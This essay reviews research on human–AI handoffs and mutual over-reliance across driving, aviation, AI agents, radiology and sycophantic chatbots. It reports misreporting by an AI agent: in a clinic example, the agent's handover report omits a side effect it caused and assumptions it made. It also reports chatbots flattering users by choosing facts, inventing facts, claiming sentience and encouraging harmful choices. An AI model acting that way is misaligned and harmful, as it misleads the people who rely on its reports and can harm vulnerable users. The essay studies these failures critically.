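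They propose an adaptive warning. The car would predict how long this driver needs to take over in this situation, perhaps from where she is looking and whether her hands are free, then add a safety margin. They consider the idea promising but say researchers still have to work out both the prediction and the margin. A carmaker today is therefore probably not negligent merely for leaving out adaptive warnings.

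A carmaker would be easier to criticise if its system simply gave up control after seven seconds. A car can slow down while it waits for the driver to respond, and Liang and colleagues include this fallback in their description of a normal takeover. Slowing down has its own risks in fast traffic, but it gives a driver who is slow to respond more time without requiring any prediction about her.

### Eighteen flights

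Professional pilots train for handoffs and usually have more time than drivers, but they still have trouble with them. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, and Woods summarises their findings. They used automation-centred process tracing to follow what the automation did in each event and how it helped or hindered the crew. They also traced how mismatches arose between the roles of the people, the roles of the machines and the aircraft's actual situation, and how the crew resolved them.

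One finding is that crews could not always tell who or what controlled which functions of the aircraft in its current configuration. An autopilot may control the height while another system controls the speed, and a pilot who disconnects one may still have to contend with the other. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overrode the crew's attempts to rescue a deteriorating situation, so the pilots believed they had taken over when they had not.

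Rayo and colleagues also found that the automation could change its configuration without the crew noticing, because the cockpit displayed the change poorly or not at all. When crews struggled to manage the configuration, transfers of control could be late, large, and abrupt. Suppose an engine gradually loses power and the autopilot keeps the aircraft straight by applying more and more correction. The pilots feel nothing unusual until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. The aircraft has then started to roll, and they have a few seconds to diagnose a problem that has been developing for several minutes.

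The autopilot in this example hid the problem by doing its job well. Rayo and colleagues describe the same pattern between two automated systems, where one compensates for the other's faulty behaviour and puts the aircraft in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.

The eighteen events can show how handoffs fail but not how often, because something went wrong in all of them. The same crews were also central to resolving problems by reconfiguring the automation, and flights where that worked smoothly might never have led to a report.

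The obvious remedy is to give pilots more information about the automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* recommends that the cockpit show what the automation is trying to do, whether it is approaching a limit, whether its data are valid and how the crew can intervene. In the engine example, a display of how hard the autopilot was working would have given the pilots several minutes' notice.

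More alerts don't always help, though. In a master's thesis at MIT, Perez Gago (2025) examined official reports on system failures in airliners from 2000 to 2024. Pilots were more likely to respond appropriately to a hydraulic or electrical failure when an alert message first made the crew aware of it. For failures of the autopilot and related systems, the instruments or the fuel system, messages made no substantial difference. Perez Gago links the trouble with autopilots and instruments to their complexity, which made it hard for crews to understand a failure and predict what the aircraft would do next. Rayo and colleagues add that too many alerts can make people miss the important one.

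Training may help more with this part of the handoff. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) studied crews in simulated Boeing 747 and Airbus A330 cockpits, treating each crew and its automation as one joint cognitive system. Crews that performed well tended to move often between levels of control, from handling the aircraft at that moment to planning the rest of the flight. They recommend preparing pilots better for surprises, but the result is a correlation, and strong crews may simply find it easier both to perform well and to move between levels.

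Aircraft makers cannot claim that nobody foresaw the problem. After several incidents and accidents, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a team to study it, and the team reported in June 1996. But a problem can be well known for decades and still have no affordable solution. An airline that did not train its pilots in a known mode change would probably be negligent. It is harder to call a manufacturer negligent if it chose one reasonable display over another and later learned that crews misread it.

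### Half-finished work

An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, usually hands back work rather than control of a moving vehicle. The person taking over has more time than a driver would, but may not realise that anything is missing.

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to move the appointment reminders of 400 patients to a new system. On Friday afternoon, after moving 260, the agent finds records it cannot match. It stops, as its instructions require, and reports that 260 are done and 140 remain. It doesn't mention that it switched off reminders in the old system so that nobody would get two. The receptionist plans to finish the job on Monday. Over the weekend, the remaining 140 patients get no reminders, and one misses an urgent scan.

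The report also left out the agent's decision to keep the newer phone number when a patient had two, and its assumption that a patient's language was English when the record gave none. The receptionist needed to know about both, as well as the side effect, but the agent had been told to report only its progress.

The agent at least recognised that it was stuck. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that monitors an agent and calls in a person when, for example, the agent repeats the same action or takes too long. In a test of a prototype, 75.8 percent of 512 runs succeeded without the monitor, compared with 83.6 percent of 517 runs with it. This is poor evidence for handoffs, because the monitor handed over only three times and only one of those runs succeeded. Runs without the monitor also lasted about ten millionths of a second on average, too short for a language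 model to have done any of the work.

The evidence is better on what a handover report should contain. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, had people do part of a task under time pressure and with interruptions, then write a report for whoever would continue it. The computer kept a log. The researchers' program turned the report and the log into lists of facts, matched them, discarded outdated facts, flagged contradictions and recorded where each fact came from. A language model then wrote a new report from the result.

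A test on 13 unfinished tasks estimated how much searching each handoff report would save a successor and how much misinformation it contained. Reports that combined the person's report with the log were more useful than either source alone. A language model's simple summary of both sources was about as useful, but contained substantially more misinformation. A version that put outstanding needs first was also more useful for its length than one that listed everything.

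No successor tried to finish a task from these reports, so the benefit is only an estimate. The outgoing worker was also a person, while in the clinic it was an agent. The comparison still suggests which of the clinic's problems would have been easy to prevent. An agent's log normally records the settings the agent changes, and a program could copy them into the report. A developer or clinic that left this out would have little excuse. Hospitals already have a precedent in I-PASS, a standard format for handovers between staff. In research reviewed by Bishop and colleagues, its introduction was associated with significantly fewer medical errors.

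A handoff can fail even when the recipient has access to everything. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that a record can stay the same while its meaning for the work changes. A plan may still be in the shared folder after the team has lost faith in the assumption behind it, and an agent that finds the plan will follow it. They recommend watching for when such a change matters and rebuilding a common understanding then.

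Their evidence comes from two teams and their own experience of working with agents, and they say they have not yet tested the framework prospectively. Other research they cite is consistent with it. Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2026 that giving agents files of background information raised computing costs and did not generally make them more successful. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models did less than people to establish that the two sides of a conversation understood each other. A nurse taking over a patient can ask what a colleague meant by "stable", and the colleague may then realise that the word was misleading. An agent's report may be so fluent that nobody thinks to ask what its terms mean.

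In the clinic, a short conversation on Friday could have brought up the decision about phone numbers, which was in the log among hundreds of other entries. The assumption about language is harder to catch, because if the agent treated a blank field as English without marking this as a choice, the problem would not appear in the log or in a summary of it. A developer could require agents to list every blank they fill in, but nobody can write such a rule in advance for every kind of assumption, and asking a person to confirm them all would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

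## What happens when each side relies on the other to catch errors?

Many AI systems finish a task themselves and leave a person to check the result. Suppose a tool misses 5 percent of the tumours in a hospital's scans, and a radiologist working alone misses 10 percent. If she checks every scan the tool has read, the hospital might expect the pair to miss only 0.5 percent, which is 10 percent of 5 percent. This is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that she finds the tumours the tool missed as easily as any others. If she misses 60 percent of the tumours the tool missed, the pair misses 3 percent of all tumours, six times as many as the hospital expected.

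Testing the radiologist and the tool separately would not reveal the problem. Out of 100 tumours, she could miss three of the five that the tool missed and seven of the 95 that it found, and her own miss rate would still be 10 percent. Together they would still miss fewer tumours than either would alone. The danger is that the hospital, believing that the pair misses only 0.5 percent, will drop other safeguards, such as having a second radiologist read each scan.

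Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output or action when checking it would have revealed an error. It can be mutual, with the person relying on the AI to be right and the AI designed on the assumption that the person will catch its errors.

### Why do both miss the same cases?

Some cases are hard for everyone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 members of the public on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. The model answered 68.9 percent of the test questions correctly, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9 percent. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5 percent of the questions, but the actual figure was 8.9 percent. The majority vote was right on only about three in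 ten of the questions the model got wrong, compared with about half of all questions.

Shared evidence has a similar effect. If a shadow on a scan hides a tumour, the software and the radiologist may both miss it, and a second look at the same scan cannot reveal a tumour that the scan doesn't show.

People may also try less hard when they know that someone or something else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it in 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for 96 defects. One group worked alone, while the other saw marks from a robot arm that they believed had already inspected the boards. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students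 working with the robot.

The robot missed about 5 percent of the defects, and its partners missed 34 percent of those instead of the 15 percent that people missed alone. About 1.8 percent of all defects got past both, compared with the 0.8 percent expected from the solo results. That is still far less than the roughly 20 percent of all defects that the students missed when working alone.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched, how much of each picture they uncovered or how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people paired with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. A supervisor would have seen them doing their job properly. The study was small, and the difference in the number of defects found passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test.

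Research on pairs of people suggests that whether they put in less effort when they share a task depends on the setting. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring an automated system together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone. Cymek's own experiment imitated the reading of mammograms. Second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but the pair still found 6.1 of nine hidden targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone.

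Working with a machine doesn't necessarily make people feel less responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants considering a team's moral failure rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average if their teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a human. That fits the circuit-board experiment, where people felt responsible but still missed the defects.

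### Can good advice make a decision worse?

Even someone who pays full attention can lose from accurate advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how. They define the value of information, v, as the most that a signal could reduce a person's expected loss if she used it perfectly. Let H stand for what the person knows and A for the AI's output. The marginal value of the AI is then

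v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

which is the value of both together minus the value of what she already knew. An AI that works from the same X-ray as a radiologist may have a high v(A), which is what a benchmark measures, and a v(A|H) close to zero.

The person's actual gain is v(A|H) minus a penalty for using the AI's output imperfectly. If the penalty exceeds v(A|H), the AI makes her decisions worse. Amin and colleagues focus on one imperfection, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's output as independent of what she already knows. The damage depends on the information overlap, the share of the AI's information that she already has.

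Suppose a doctor estimates the size of a tumour, and an estimate from general statistics alone would have an expected squared error of 1. Her examination gives her ten equally informative clues, which reduce the error to 0.500. The AI bases its estimate on five clues of the same quality, but she already has four of them. She knows exactly how accurate the AI is and gives its estimate the weight that five new clues would deserve, so she effectively counts four clues twice. Her expected squared error rises to 0.528. Combining the two estimates perfectly would have lowered it to 0.493, which is 0.007 better than her estimate alone and 0.035 better than the result of double counting.

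This doctor is mistaken about where the AI's information comes from, not about how accurate it is, and unlike the clinician who deferred to her tool on every rare scan, she never gives up her own view. She may have no way of knowing the AI's sources. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which the top usability problem with AI programming assistants was that users could not tell which parts of their code or comments the assistant was relying on.

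The model has three regimes. The table applies the model's formulas to a person whose own clues are as informative as the general statistics, as in the example. "Strength" is how informative the AI is compared with the person.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low (45 percent) | The pair, until the AI's strength reaches about 1.5; then the AI alone |
| Intermediate (67 percent) | The person alone up to about 0.7; the pair up to about 1.1; then the AI alone |
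| High (80 percent) | The person alone until the AI matches her; then the AI alone |

The boundary between low and intermediate overlap is always 50 percent. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap depends on how much the person knows, and here it is 75 percent. Above 75 percent, the pair is never the best choice, however good the AI becomes.

The AI alone eventually does best in all three rows only because the model assumes that people never learn to use it better. A person who combined the information perfectly would always add something. Amin and colleagues have not measured the overlap in any real job, so nobody can yet say which row describes radiology. The model still shows that a hospital could buy an accurate tool, tell its staff truthfully how accurate it is, and get worse decisions.

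Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence than it seems. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. Taken alone, a flag from either means a 6.5 percent chance that the patient is ill. If both flag the patient and their judgments are independent, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if the doctor also flags half of the healthy people whom the AI wrongly flags, with everything else unchanged, two flags mean only about a 9 percent chance. A doctor who still assumes 83 percent may treat many healthy people. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the AI is a chatbot and the doctor has already told it what she thinks.

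### Do people and AI do better together in practice?

Experiments usually find that AI helps people, but that the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. On average, pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations below their better member working alone. Pairs tended to outperform the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

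*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it had results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

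For patients, the 0.53 may matter more than the 0.35. If a doctor improves by using an AI, her patients are better off than before, even if the AI alone would have done better still. Comparing the team with the better of the two is also a strict test, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores, and luck tends to inflate the higher score.

Even when AI assistance improves average performance, it can make performance much worse in the cases where the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.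 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These drops overstate the harm compared with reading unaided, because correct suggestions presumably raised the first figure in each pair. The fake product also erred more often than most hospitals would tolerate.

Training people to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors trained to use AI could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. The advice contained errors for one group but not for the control group. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9 percent, and the group with flawed advice scored about 14 points lower.

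In one experiment, Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong.

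People did no worse on the model's errors than they had unaided, and an assistant can hardly help much when it favours the wrong answer. The researchers conclude that people over-relied on the model, which therefore seems too strong. Still, the result shows that a person with this kind of help is a poor safeguard, because she corrects few of the errors she is there to catch, even though her overall score goes up. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have caught more.

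Other people rely on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a language model to some doctors and only conventional resources to others. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The doctors who had the model either did not get its best answers or did not accept them.

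The most encouraging results come from a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then made a final choice. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent. They did better than either the people or the AIs alone, and in 5.5 percent of cases they reached a correct answer that nobody had given at first.

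These players knew the subject well, could talk to each other, and watched each AI succeed and fail over many rounds, advantages that a night nurse may lack. Over-reliance was also fairly rare in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing any advice, then switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other.

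Pairs may also do well where the aim is to produce more. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who worked with an AI each submitted 50 percent more advertisements than people who worked with another person, and made about 60 percent fewer direct edits to the text. Less editing may be sensible for advertisements, because a clumsy sentence injures nobody, but it would be worrying for prescriptions.

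### How do developers over-rely on users?

Suppose the developer of the tumour-finding tool wants the tool and the radiologist together to miss no more than 0.5 percent of tumours. If radiologists catch 90 percent of what the tool misses, the tool can miss 5 percent. If they catch only 40 percent, it can miss no more than about 0.8 percent. A developer who assumes 90 percent when the true figure is 40 will release a tool that misses about six times as many tumours as the target allows. Meanwhile, the radiologist may assume that nobody would sell a tool that needed her to catch nine out of ten of its misses.

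Improving the tool does not necessarily help. Suppose an earlier version missed 10 percent of tumours and radiologists, who distrusted it, missed 30 percent of those, so 3 percent got past both. The new version misses only 5 percent, but radiologists have come to trust it and now miss 60 percent of the tumours it misses, so 3 percent still get past both. The gain may not cancel out so exactly in real teams, but Amin and colleagues cite 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues in which updates that made an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse.

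Simkute and colleagues describe how generative AI has shifted many jobs from producing work toward evaluating it, and argue that people understand work less well when they did not do it themselves. Programmers told researchers that errors were harder to spot in generated code than in their own. In one study, users of the coding assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Coding tools are much better now, but a user who has never worked through a problem still has less idea where the answer might be wrong.

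A product's design can also discourage the checking that its developer counts on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones and cannot reliably express their uncertainty. An interface that lets users accept an answer without interruption may add to the impression that they don't need to check it.

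The usual defence is a warning that the AI can make mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The instructions warned them in several places that the fact-checker's summary and evidence could mislead them and that its verdict could be wrong. On the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than people who had no help.

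Developers can still reasonably rely on users to catch some errors. A doctor will notice that a report is about the wrong patient, and she often knows things about a patient that no software has access to. How reasonable this is depends on whether the developer has measured how often users catch the tool's errors or has only assumed it. These experiments measured it with a few dozen to a few hundred people, which a company selling diagnostic software could presumably afford too.

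### Which remedies work?

One approach is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for majority votes of people working without help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

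Jain and colleagues also compared several ways of helping people judge the difficult sentences. The best one showed only the search results and quotations that the AI fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time with the evidence and 61.5 percent without help, which was not a significant difference. With majority votes from people who had this evidence, the people and the fact-checker together reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

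In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them significantly. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them worse overall. A hospital that tested an interface on new staff might therefore have to test it again a year later.

Sending cases to people based on the AI's confidence also fails if that confidence does not predict its errors. Xu and colleagues tried this and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, which their experiment could not distinguish from chance. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than a coin toss.

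Showing users the AI's uncertainty has the same problem. When players and AIs disagreed in the trivia tournament, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence worked barely better than chance. In the fact-checking experiment, people over-relied significantly when they saw a verdict with a confidence score, but not when they saw the verdict alone. The difference between those two results may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the score reduced over-reliance.

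Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own first. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. The low rates among the trivia players and in the West Point study are consistent with that, though neither source compares them with rates for people who saw the AI's answer immediately. But committing to an answer first has a drawback. When a trivia team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AIs agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Cognitive forcing also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

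In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both can be true because, if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its answers more often will raise their average score but also lead them to accept more of its errors. The kind of explanation also matters. In the trivia tournament, players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question, which they could check for themselves.

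One simpler remedy is for developers to make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. Another is to hide the first checker's findings from the second, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Cymek's two experiments, pairs found about 70 percent of the last targets when the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and 67 percent when the second inspector could.

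Dividing the work may help more than improving the checks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better, even compared with the stronger member alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the division has to suit the task. Xu and colleagues had the AI split questions into parts and pass the uncertain ones to people. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on difficult science questions, though both figures come from small samples.

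Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of some bags, because screeners who rarely see a real weapon become worse at spotting one. A hospital could similarly plant known errors in its tool's output, provided that staff learned of each one before it affected a patient. This would keep radiologists alert and measure what share of the tool's misses they catch. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, though. If they involved only tumours that any radiologist would notice, the catch rate would be reassuringly high even if the radiologists and the tool often missed the same tumours.

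## Can a rational user and a truthful chatbot go wrong together?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user who reasons perfectly can become almost certain of something false, which may happen even when her chatbot is limited to true statements. This differs from a case where a radiologist and her software both overlook a tumour, because there both have made an error.

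Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and people like agreement. Many people suspect it causes delusional spirals, in which someone talks to a chatbot for days or weeks and becomes convinced, for example, that they have made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could cause such a spiral in someone whose reasoning had no flaws.

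### One round of conversation

The user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she starts at 50-50. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of suggesting safety and a 2/5 chance of suggesting danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
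3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the answer that will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of the two at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the report she received.

At first she assumes the chatbot is always impartial, so a report of danger raises her probability of danger from 50 percent to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60 percent. Each report of danger multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5.

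Here are three possible rounds with a chatbot that always flatters but never invents anything.

| Round | Her opinion | Facts collected | Fact reported | Her new belief in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | One for each side | Danger | 60% |
| 2 | Dangerous | One for each side | Danger | 69% |
| 3 | Dangerous | Two for safety | Safety | 60% |

Four of the six facts favoured safety, and someone who saw all six would put the chance of danger at 31 percent. She saw only three of them, all true, and put it at 60 percent.

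### How often does she end up deluded?

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes at least 99 percent confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Reaching that confidence takes 12 more reports of danger than of safety. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They chose the settings arbitrarily but report that the pattern does not depend strongly on them.

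An impartial chatbot almost never causes a spiral. The chance that reports pointing the wrong way ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 percent. If the chatbot may invent facts to please her, the rate of spirals is significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and reaches 50 percent at π = 1, when she receives no information from the outside world. A chatbot that invents facts at random also causes spirals, but fewer, because its inventions don't follow her opinions.

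Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowers the rate, but at π = 0.1 it is still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The model's settings imply a rate of about 15 percent for a truthful chatbot that always flatters. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, such a chatbot can find a true fact that supports her 64 percent of the time, whereas an impartial one would report such a fact 40 percent of the time. While she is undecided, the facts still move her towards the truth on average. Once she is more than about 71 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, the average answer moves her further from the truth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also models a user who can settle into either of two opposed beliefs, one of them delusional.

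The next user knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, so she estimates that rate, π, together with whether vaccines are dangerous. Suppose she has concluded that a truthful chatbot always flatters. If she says "dangerous" and gets a fact suggesting danger, her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50 to only 57 percent, because such facts are easy to find. A fact suggesting safety would lower it to 31 percent, because the chatbot would offer one only if it had no fact suggesting danger.

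A user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her is well protected. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, notes that the scale on the graph of her spirals runs only to 1.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for the unsuspecting user. If the chatbot may invent facts, her rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then falls as the flattery becomes obvious. If the chatbot sticks to true facts, her rate is significantly higher from π = 0.2 upwards and keeps rising, which makes the truthful chatbot more dangerous for her. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them. She can also ignore a chatbot that makes everything up, but she still learns something from true facts.

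If this informed user starts at 50-50 and understands the chatbot's strategy, she is right at least 99 percent of the times she becomes 99 percent sure. She can therefore reach that confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. The model produces large effects only when the user doesn't suspect flattery. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters with a billion users. That is true, but the result for the informed user is still much weaker than the one for the unsuspecting user.

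### Is nobody at fault?

In theory, this is an unusually clear example of an unsafe combination of sound parts. The chatbot's answers are all true and the user's inferences are all logical. The harm comes from the loop between them, in which her opinion determines which facts she sees, and those facts then shape her next opinion.

The unsuspecting user does hold one false belief, that the chatbot chooses its facts without regard to what she said. Her mistake is related to correlation neglect, because she treats an echo of her own opinion as independent evidence. The mistake seems forgivable, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

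The chatbot is harder to defend than the user. A doctor who answered a worried parent with only the frightening studies would be misleading her, even if every study was real. Training produced the chatbot's habit of choosing facts to please, developers can test for it, and the model includes a safer alternative, the impartial chatbot. According to PPC Land, a wrongful-death suit filed in San Francisco in June 2026 argues that training a chatbot to be sycophantic is a product defect. The filing does not settle whether such training meets the legal tests for a design defect.

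A developer could answer that users want facts relevant to their questions, so someone who asks about allergic reactions should hear about allergic reactions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) links sycophancy about facts to a chatbot's useful ability to learn from what users tell it, and treats separating the two as an unsolved problem. That is a serious defence for a developer who measured the sycophancy and reduced it as far as was practical, but not for one who never measured it.

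### Do people behave like the model?

The closest experimental match is *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), in which 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and got another example. Someone who guesses "even numbers increasing by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both that guess and the actual rule.

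With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 percent of people found the rule, and their confidence in their guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100 over the three rounds. When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot's results were similar to those of one instructed to confirm people's guesses. However, the conversations were short, and people have little attachment to a theory about even numbers.

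In the three experiments of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots also made political opinions more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts drove that effect, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This supports the idea that a chatbot's selection of facts affects opinions more than its compliments do.

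Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference between the chatbots caused the result. But the study had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the unflattering one making people more apologetic. In a separate experiment with written replies, flattery swayed people just as much whether they believed the reply came from an AI or a human.

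*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test of a truthfulness rule. People who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for it. Their belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When GPT-4o was also instructed to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. As in Chandra and colleagues' model, truthfulness helped a lot but did not solve the problem. The comparison with the model is imperfect because this chatbot was trying to persuade people rather than please them, and about 6 percent of its checkable claims were false even with the accuracy instruction.

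Chatbots can also correct beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI that argued against it, and their belief fell 12.5 points more than a control group's. Among people who received a single tailored message instead, it fell 10.3 points more. In the model, nobody argues against the unsuspecting user's belief.

### What the documented cases can show

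Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and broke off contact with his family. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases, and that serious ones had been linked to at least 14 deaths. Torres eventually suspected the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

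In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to classify the messages and found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of replies. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Because these chatbots were far from truthful, the logs are poor evidence for the version of the model in which nobody says anything false.

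They also differ from the simulations in length. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven rounds, which is too few to get 12 reports ahead. But some users came back for hundreds of conversations and may have carried their beliefs from one to the next.

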